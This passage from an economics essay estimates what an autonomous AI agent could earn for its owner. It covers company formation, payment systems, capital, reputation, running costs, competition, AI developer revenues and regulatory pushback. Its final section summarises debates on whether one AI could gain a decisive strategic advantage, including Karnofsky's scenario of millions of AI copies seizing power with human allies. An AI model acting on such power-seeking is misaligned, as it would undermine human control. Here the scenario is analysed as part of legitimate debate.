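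The most useful part for a new business may be that the committee could exempt it from a licensing requirement if the agency that enforces it agrees. But the programme would last only 30 months and exclude banking. Quinn (2026) reports in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that nobody had introduced the bill by 19 November. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) oppose it in *The Rights Monster*, arguing that companies run only by machines would put humanity on a slippery slope to losing control. They want a person in control of every AI system. For now, it is simpler for a person to form an ordinary company and let an agent run it, as Andon Labs did with its shop.

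Licences can take longer. A capable agent would know enough to pass the real estate broker exam, but the licence goes to a person, who may have to spend months on required courses first. Running more copies of the agent doesn't shorten that time. The owner can avoid the delay by working with someone who already has a licence and giving them part of the income.

Tax slows growth in some businesses more than in others. The US federal government takes 21% of a company's profit, so a trading company that would otherwise double its money each year grows by 79% instead. After five years it has 18 times its starting money rather than 32 times. A startup that spends its whole margin on advertising can usually deduct that spending, so it has little taxable profit while it grows.

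### Bank accounts and payment systems

*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) notes that banks ask for documents an agent can't have, such as a passport. The new payment systems for agents get around this by connecting each agent to a person. MoonPay's *MoonAgents Card* describes a virtual card an agent can use after its owner verifies their identity. Circle's *agent-wallet-policy* describes limits on what an agent can spend in USDC, a stablecoin (a digital token designed to stay worth a dollar). Changing the limits requires a one-time code from a human.

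Most of these systems are for spending, but Visa launched an experimental wallet in November 2026 that lets agents earn money. CryptoPotato's *Visa Launches AI Agent Wallet That Lets US Users Earn OUSD* gives the example of a $10 job to make a 15-second video advertisement. The money, in another stablecoin, goes to the agent owner's wallet. On the first marketplace to use the system, work is more like a prize competition than a job, because several agents can attempt the same task and the client pays only for the result it accepts.

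The wallet's limits would also stop an owner from expanding quickly. It is invitation-only, and by default an agent asks its owner before every payment. One Visa card covers up to 25 agents, so a thousand copies would need 40 cards. The wallet doesn't accept prepaid cards, which rules out the $100 card that Running Unattended gave its agent, Tally.

Banks and retailers disagree about how much to let agents do. Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up* reports that agents can use cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup with the cardholder's permission, while JPMorgan Chase has been blocking them. All four banks recently restricted agents' access to consumer deposit accounts. Amazon has blocked purchases by Meta's agent, but Walmart lets agents buy. Some card companies plan to treat a cardholder who authorises an agent like one who lends a card to a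 relative, so the cardholder might have to pay for the agent's mistakes.

An agent that sells things can avoid much of this, because its company can take payments through an ordinary merchant account. The restrictions matter more when the agent has to buy supplies or move money between accounts. The owner can step in to do these things, though this slows the agent down somewhat. The industry may also ease the restrictions over time. Visa announced in November that more than 140 participants were joining a programme to test agents' payments, and it expects others to join throughout 2027. One executive at a card technology company told reporters that banks could delay agents' shopping "for a year or two", though his company is working on such payments.

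### Starting capital

An agent that starts with nothing has to earn its own capital. The document editor in the opening example nets $5,000 a month, so it would need 20 months to save the $100,000 that both Suleyman's test and Andon Market start with. A capable agent that nets $480 on one freelance job a day would need about seven months. Ten copies would need three weeks if they all had clients.

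A lender could provide the money sooner, but it would want collateral in case the agent didn't repay. Xu proposes that agents use their reputation as collateral, so that an agent that defaults damages its record. This can work only if the record is worth more than the loan. If a good record adds $500 a month to an agent's profit and the lender expects that to last a year, the record can secure a loan of at most $6,000. A new agent has no record to offer, so until it builds one, lenders will look at its owner's income, property and credit history instead.

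Investors might judge an agent by its results, which accumulate faster in some activities than in others. Even an excellent trading strategy takes about five months to distinguish from luck, and running more copies of it adds no evidence because they win and lose together. Freelance jobs are closer to independent tests. In the earlier example of $200 jobs, an agent breaks even if clients accept about 28% of its work. An agent with that acceptance rate would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting at least nine out of ten jobs accepted. Ten copies could do the jobs at the same time, so an investor might have good evidence of the agent's skill within weeks.

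That evidence may not be enough to attract money. An investor who can rent the same model doesn't need the agent's owner, unless the owner has customers, private data or a head start. A good acceptance rate also doesn't show how many clients the agent can find.

An established firm can skip most of these steps. C.H. Robinson's quoting agent had more than 1,600 requests a day to work on from the start, while GPT-5.6 Sol had to find its own customers. The next table compares the two situations for a capable agent. The seven months is based on an assumed rate of one $480 job a day, and the other times are rough estimates.

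| | New owner with $350 | Established firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company, bank and payment accounts | days to weeks | already open |
| Licence, if needed | months, or a share for a partner | usually held |
| $100,000 to invest | 7 months | available now |
| First customer | weeks to months | existing customers |
| Record that customers can check | months to years | existing record |
| Internal approval and security checks | none | weeks to months |

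The new owner can deal with several of these delays at once, so the total delay is less than their sum. An established firm also has more to lose than a new business, which may have only one client. A bad mistake could end contracts the firm has held for years, so it may give its agent less freedom. A new owner with a good product can also get an established firm's advantages by working with the firm or selling the business to it, as Maor Shlomo did when he sold Base44 to Wix.

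### Reputation

Customers look at ratings and references because they often can't judge the work in advance. *The Value of Reputation on eBay* (2006), by Paul Resnick and colleagues, measured how much a good record is worth. An established dealer sold matching batches of vintage postcards under his usual name and under new names. Buyers paid about 8% more for those sold under his usual name. The difference is probably larger for a broker or an accountant, since their customers risk much more.

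Copies can build a record faster if they all work under one company's name. Fifty copies that each do a two-week job could bring in fifty reviews in about two weeks, while a single copy doing one job at a time would need almost two years. But customers sometimes want to know things that extra copies can't show any sooner, such as whether a tax return survives an audit or how a fund does in a crash.

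Sharing a track record makes more sense for copies of an agent than for people. Two accountants at the same firm may differ a lot, but two copies with the same instructions and tools will do very similar work, so a review of one is good evidence about the other. Copies also share the same faults. If the agent misunderstands a rule about sales tax, fifty copies could get fifty clients' accounts wrong in the same week, and the company would get fifty bad reviews. Trying each new kind of work with a few copies first would be safer, but it would slow growth.

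An agent's record becomes less useful when its owner replaces the model. Customers who rated the old version don't know how well the new one works, and might not know the model has changed. Xu suggests technical proofs of which model an agent is running. Xu also wants separate records for different kinds of work, since an agent that reviews code well may be a poor creative writer. Separate records would be fairer to customers, but an agent would have to start again in each new field.

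New agents face a further problem because a new name is easy to get. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Resnick showed that when people can abandon a bad reputation by changing their name, others have good reason to distrust every newcomer. Honest newcomers then have to accept worse terms until they have a record. A capable agent couldn't overcome this distrust with promises alone, because a dishonest one could make the same promises. An owner whom customers already know could help immediately, because the owner would lose something if the agent cheated.

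### Running costs

An agent costs money while it waits for its first payment. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give a condition for breaking even:

> expected revenue ≥ model + tools + servers + transaction fees + retries

All of these cover the same period, such as a day. Retries are the model calls and other costs wasted when the agent fails and tries again.

The cost of running a model varies widely. Qu and colleagues cite about $1 an hour, or $24 a day, for MiniMax M2.5, an inexpensive model. GPT-5.6 Sol probably cost $347.50 for the day it ran GutCheck. Suppose that these sums include retries, that tools cost another $5 a day and a server $2 a day, and that the agent does the same $200 jobs as before, each of which brings in $180 after the website's fee.

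| | MiniMax M2.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost per day | $31 | $354.50 |
| Accepted jobs needed to break even | one every 6 days | two a day |
| Time that $350 lasts without income | 11 days | just under a day |

Some agents have earned less than even the lower cost of running them. Qu and colleagues mention one that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Running it all week at $31 a day would have cost $217.

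A more capable model can lose money if the agent has too few clients. GPT-5.6 Sol would net $365.50 a day if it completed four accepted jobs a day, but it would lose $294.50 a day if the owner could find only one client every three days. MiniMax M2.5 would net $29 a day with one job every three days. A new agent with few clients may therefore have to use a cheaper model, which could lead to worse reviews and make clients even harder to find.

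An agent that meets the condition can still run out of money, because the condition concerns expected revenue. Suppose the agent using MiniMax M2.5 has a 20% chance of completing an accepted job each day. Its expected revenue is then $36 a day, slightly more than its $31 daily cost. But there is a 9% chance that it completes none in the first 11 days, which would leave the owner with $9 of an initial $350.

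More copies don't solve this, since each one adds its own costs. A more skilled agent wastes less on retries, and falling model prices will help everyone, including the agent's rivals. The owner can also save money right away by switching the agent off when it has nothing to do. In the 60-day sale, the owner then pays for the model and tools for only 6 days, but for the server throughout. That costs $294 with MiniMax M2.5, so the $350 would last until the customer paid. With GPT-5.6 Sol it costs $2,235, and the model would have to finish the six days' work in about 15 hours to stay within $350.

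## What limits the total an agent can earn

If an agent stays solvent until its customers pay, its owner can expand by adding copies or renting a better model, but income doesn't keep rising in proportion to either. Each activity has a limit, such as the amount a trading strategy can invest profitably or the prize money on offer. Even an owner who tries every activity at once has to share customers with rivals.

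### Sharing a market with rivals

In 1838 the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot worked out what happens when several firms sell the same product and each one decides how much to sell. Suppose the price is a − b × total sales, so demand is a straight line, and each sale costs every firm c. If each firm picks the quantity that earns it the most, given what the others sell, then each of n firms sells (a − c) / (b × (n + 1)). Multiplying sales by the margin over cost gives

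> combined profit of n firms = 4n / (n + 1)² × a monopolist's profit

The contract translation costs $5 in computing. Suppose no client would pay $1,005 or more for it, and each $1 below that price brings in one more job a month.

| Owners with equal agents | Price | Jobs a month | Combined profit a month | Share of a monopolist's profit | Profit per owner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $505 | 500 | $250,000 | 100% | $250,000 |
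| 2 | $338 | 667 | $222,000 | 89% | $111,000 |
| 10 | $96 | 909 | $82,600 | 33% | $8,260 |
| 100 | $15 | 990 | $9,800 | 4% | $98 |

All the copies under one owner count as a single firm here. An owner with a thousand copies and no rivals would have them do 500 translations a month in total and give them other work the rest of the time. If each copy tried to maximise its own profit, the thousand together would earn about $1,000 a month. An owner can prevent that with one instruction, but rival owners can't lawfully agree to limit their output.

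Each further gain in skill also adds less to earnings. Suppose the better agent needs $5 of computing for each translation, and the only rival has a weaker agent that needs $105. The better agent's owner then earns about $134,000 a month, compared with $111,000 against an equal rival. If the rival's cost rises to $505, the rival can't make a profit even at the monopoly price, so the better agent has the whole market. After that, cutting the better agent's cost from $5 to nothing would raise its owner's profit by only 1%.

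The percentages in the table depend on the assumptions about competition and demand. If the owners compete by setting prices, and clients always choose the cheapest, two equal owners are enough to push the price down to $5. Loyal customers or differences between the products would keep prices higher. Condorelli and Szentes (2021), in *Surplus Sharing in Cournot Oligopoly*, work out the many ways profits and customers' gains can divide when demand isn't a straight line.

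The first owner of a capable agent would be a monopolist until someone else had one. Leads between AI models have been short. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models anyone can download trailed the best private ones by about three months on average. A few months later, it put the average gap between Chinese and American models at seven months. If nine equal rivals enter the translation market after three months, the first owner makes about $824,000 in the first year, 91% of it before the rivals enter. A seven-month lead would bring in about $1.8 million.

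In practice, profits might fade more slowly than this, because rivals who match a model still have to win over its customers. But the lead belongs to the model's developer, since everyone who rents the model gets it on the same day.

### How much of the value an innovator keeps

An agent that invents something new doesn't have to share an existing market, but most of an invention's value usually goes to other people. The Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators in the United States kept about 2.2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. Customers got nearly all the rest through lower prices and better products.

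Nordhaus reached this figure from two others. Innovators captured about 7% of the value at first, and their profits then shrank by about 20% a year. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary of his work, attributes the shrinkage to expired or unenforced patents, imitators, and better products that come along later. A simplified version of the calculation is

> share kept = initial share × r / (r + d)

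where r is the yearly rate at which people discount future gains and d is the rate at which the profits shrink. With r at 9%, an initial share of 7% and a d of 20% give Nordhaus's 2.2%. If rivals were so quick that half the profit disappeared every three months, the innovator would keep only about 0.2%.

A patent can slow this down. If it stopped the shrinkage entirely for 20 years and the profit then vanished, the share would rise to 5.8%. The patent would probably also raise the initial 7%, since nobody could copy the invention while the patent lasted. But an agent's owner may have trouble getting a patent. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a US appeals court held that only a human can be an inventor, so an invention made by an agent with no human contribution might not qualify.

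Secrecy is most effective when customers never see how the product works. Renaissance kept Medallion's methods private for three decades, and the fund's trades revealed little about the research behind them. An app is much harder to protect because any rival can open it and see what it does.

The 2.2% is an average for the whole economy, which Nordhaus inferred from profits and productivity, so it is a poor guide to any particular invention. It also includes only profit above an ordinary return on capital. Even at 2.2%, an agent whose inventions were worth $1 trillion to the world would earn its owner $22 billion.

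### What AI developers earn

The revenue of companies that sell AI models gives some idea of how fast customers will pay for AI work. Anthropic has grown fastest. Its annualized revenue was about $1 billion at the end of 2024 and $9 billion a year later, according to the investment firm InterCapital, and it reached $47 billion in May 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The latest figures, which the company disclosed before it sold shares to the public, are about $71 billion at the end of September and $81 billion a month later, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*.

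That is growth of about 22% a month for 22 months, only slightly slower than Cursor's on the way to its first $1 billion. This pace can't last much longer, because another two and a half years of it would make Anthropic's revenue as large as the US economy, about $31 trillion a year. Growth already slowed to 14% in October.

OpenAI's figures are less certain because they come mostly from unnamed people. In September 2026, news outlets reported annualised revenue of $70 billion. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected this to $50 billion the following month. The $70 billion was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by the method Anthropic uses to count sales through cloud providers such as Amazon. If a customer pays $100 for a model through one of these providers, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut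 as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales. By Anthropic's method, the two companies' revenues were almost level in September.

| July to September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source | filing with the US securities regulator | unnamed people |
| Revenue | $16.96 billion | about $10 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 47% | nearly 50% |
| Operating result | loss of $0.57 billion | loss of $10.9 billion (adjusted) |

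Anthropic's revenue and loss in this table come from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). OpenAI's revenue and both growth rates come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which notes that OpenAI declined to comment. Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* gives OpenAI's loss, which equals $1.09 per dollar of revenue.

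Neither company made an operating profit that quarter, though Anthropic had made one of $974 million the quarter before. Anthropic also reported a net loss of about $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, but most of it came from changes in the estimated value of its convertible notes and similar contracts, which have little to do with selling AI.

The cost of computing is the bigger worry. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic has committed to spend about $901 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that almost all of it is for computing. Anthropic must spend about $452 billion of that before the end of 2030, an average of $106 billion a year. It must therefore keep growing just to pay for the computing it has already committed to buy.

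These sums are also far from the income of one agent. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, and more than 11,900 of its customers each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year. Those customers use many copies of several models, often to help their own staff with their work. What they pay Anthropic is a cost to them, and nobody knows how much they earn from the work in return. They are evidently keen to buy more of it, since customers who were already paying a year ago now spend about nine times as much. (A few of them may be experimenting and will cut back later.)

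For a capable agent's owner, the most useful part of this evidence is that a company with existing customers and a trusted product can add $10 billion to its run rate in a month. But both companies rent their models to almost anyone who will pay, including their customers' rivals. A developer with a capable agent could instead keep it private and use it to run businesses. Those businesses would need to bring in more than $81 billion a year to match Anthropic's revenue from renting, before counting the costs of either approach.

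### When one earner gets too large

Other people can also change the rules. In January 1980, the main American silver exchange restricted how much silver a trader could hold and then, for a time, allowed only orders that reduced existing positions. Its main targets were the brothers Nelson Bunker and William Herbert Hunt, who had borrowed money to buy much of the available supply. Silver fell from about $50 an ounce that month to less than $11 in late March, and the Hunts couldn't cover their losses.

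Courts later held the Hunts liable for manipulation. An agent that keeps to lawful income would avoid the worst of what they did, but it might still come under suspicion. In July 2025, India's securities regulator accused Jane Street of manipulating a share index, barred it from the country's markets and ordered it to hand over about $570 million. Jane Street denied the accusation, deposited the money and was soon free to trade again. The regulator also revealed that the firm had made over $4 billion from trading in India in just over two years. A very profitable agent would attract similar attention, and it could lose weeks of income before anyone established whether it had done anything wrong.

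In *Superintelligence 8*, a discussion from a reading group on Bostrom's book, one member worried that a trading AI could collect trillions of dollars and give its owners dangerous power. Another replied that the world would permanently close the stock markets before letting one trader become that dominant, and that people would then have to buy shares in person and on paper. That is probably too confident, since pension funds and companies also depend on those markets. Exchanges could instead limit the size of one owner's positions, which would be much less disruptive.

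A government can also refuse to buy from a company. The US Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026, which threatened the company's sales to the military and to military contractors. A federal court in California later ruled the designation unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). Even if an owner wins such a case, customers who left during it may not return.

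Governments can raise taxes on profits within months. When energy prices jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine, the British government announced an extra 25% tax on the profits of oil and gas producers in May 2022, on top of the 40% they already paid, and later raised the extra tax to 38%. If an agent's profits were taxed at the same combined rate of 78%, its owner would keep 22 cents of each dollar. The owner could move the business to another country, but the countries where its customers live could still tax its sales.

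Antitrust action is much slower. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020. A judge ruled against the company in August 2024 and chose the remedies in September 2025, without forcing it to sell its Chrome browser. The revenue of its parent company, Alphabet, rose from $183 billion in 2020 to $350 billion in 2024. If an agent's income grew as fast as Anthropic's has, it would increase elevenfold in a year. An antitrust case would therefore probably come too late to stop that income from becoming very large, though it could still limit what the agent's owner did next.

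Voters may object to AI in general before any single owner dominates. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) suggests that AI contributed to large gains in the November 2026 midterm elections for the Democrats, who were sceptical of data centres. Restrictions on building data centres would make computing scarcer and more expensive for every agent, but they could help an owner who already had enough by keeping new rivals out.

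### Could one agent outgrow everyone else?

Bostrom thought that a single AI project might get so far ahead that nobody could stop it, which he called a decisive strategic advantage. In *Superintelligence*, he argued that this depends mainly on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that took days, one project would almost certainly finish before a second one started, but over decades several would probably advance together. Money matters in his account partly because it buys computers that can make the AI more capable.

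In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for a fast rise because an AI that improves its own design gets better at making the next improvement. He argued that one small group's system could overtake the rest of the world this way, since the gains would build up inside that system without passing through the wider economy.

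Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AIs wouldn't need to be smarter than people to defeat humanity. He estimated that the computing power used to create the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. Those copies could give human allies valuable inventions and instructions for making a lot of money, and the allies could rent servers for the copies. Much of this scenario goes beyond lawful income because Karnofsky is concerned with AIs that seize power, but its hundreds of millions of AI workers resemble a capable agent running a very large number of copies.

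Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, objected to the assumption that a big gain in intelligence brings an equally big gain in power. *Superintelligence 8* quotes his review of Bostrom's book, in which he pointed out that a small increase in brain size came before humanity's rise, but a much larger increase before that had brought our ancestors no such power. He suggested that a computer might be to a person what an elephant is to a mouse, more intelligent but not correspondingly more powerful. Greater skill at earning money can likewise bring in very little extra, as in a contest with a fixed prize.

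A member of the reading group replied that people became powerful by accumulating knowledge over generations, and that an AI could learn all of it at the start. Most of the objection also doesn't apply to Karnofsky's argument, which relies on the number of workers and not on how clever each one is. It has a different weakness as an argument about earnings, because several hundred million copies would push down the price of whatever they sold. A defender of the argument could answer that the copies would invent new things to sell.

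Hanson agrees that AI could make the economy grow very fast. *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a future economy of copied human minds that doubles about every month. But he doubts that one project would get most of the gain. He thinks being good at many things takes a huge number of separate tools and pieces of knowledge, and no small group could build them faster than the rest of the world builds and trades them. Other firms would copy the best ideas or buy access to them, so many owners would share the fast growth.

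In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy, because companies have to reorganise their work and safety rules limit its use where mistakes are dangerous. They also predict that AI won't do much better than trained people, particularly teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections. An AI's win in a season of the Metaculus Cup is slight evidence against that prediction, though the AI wasn't competing with such a team.

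Anthropic's revenue can be consistent with slow change, though it may not seem so, because it measures what companies spend on AI, and they could spend a lot before AI made them much more productive. Electricity was slow in this way too. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* notes that the first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity didn't overtake steam as a source of power in the US economy until 1920.

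Economists disagree widely about how much AI will add to yearly growth over the next decade. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) collects estimates from 0.1% to 30%. It attributes the range to disagreement over whether AI can learn work that has no clear measure of success, whether regulation and habit will keep firms from using it, and whether it can automate research. At the low end, Daron Acemoglu of MIT expects AI to raise US productivity by a total of 0.71% over ten years. Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia has scenarios with growth of 18% a year. On a yearly basis, the difference is about 250-fold. AI Frontiers gives it as 25-fold because it compares Acemoglu's ten-year total with Korinek's yearly rate.

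Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, comes closest to asking what capable agents would add. His model, published by the research organisation RAND, compares a world that has only AI tools with one that also has AI agents that match people at their tasks and can copy themselves. On average, the economy with agents grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster, and by 2045 it is about 3.6 times as large. Steady extra growth of 3.8 points would make it only about twice as large after 20 years, but growth explodes in some of the simulations, which raises the averages. In the median simulation, the advantage is 2.6 points. Sytsma also assumes that developers solve the safety problems and that the transition costs little.

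Inference Magazine expects AI to add 3 to 9 percentage points to yearly economic growth, probably near the low end. It also doubts that one developer's AI would get far ahead of the others, because AI research is limited by computing power for experiments rather than by the number of researchers. A member of Google's Gemini team guessed that ten times the computing power would make the programme about five times faster. Copies of an AI researcher would use the same chips as the experiments, so running them makes sense only if their ideas are better than those of the best people. By this reasoning, a capable agent, which only equals the best people, would speed up AI research only slightly. That seems too pessimistic, because the agent could also write code that reduces the computing power each experiment needs.

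The two sides could agree on how fast an agent's income will grow but disagree about whether it will dominate. Suppose an owner earns $10 billion this year and that income doubles every year for ten years, in a world economy that starts at about $120 trillion.

| Growth of the world economy | Owner's yearly income after ten years | Share of world output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% a year | $10 trillion | 6% |
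| 30% a year | $10 trillion | 0.6% |
| 100% a year | $10 trillion | 0.008% |

Bostrom and Yudkowsky think one AI could grow much faster than the economy around it. Hanson thinks that whatever makes it grow so fast would soon make everyone else grow at a similar rate. In that case, the AI's owner would become immensely rich but never get a large share of the economy.

So far, AI companies look more like Hanson's picture. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026, according to Financial Express, so Claude already does much of the work of improving Anthropic's AI. But OpenAI's revenue grew at least as fast that quarter. The gains at Anthropic are also going to many people. Its seven co-founders together own about 10% of the company, though that stake was worth nearly $150 billion at the price of its first public shares. Yudkowsky's side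 could fairly reply that people still direct the research at both companies, and that a lead would begin to widen only once an AI could direct the research without them.
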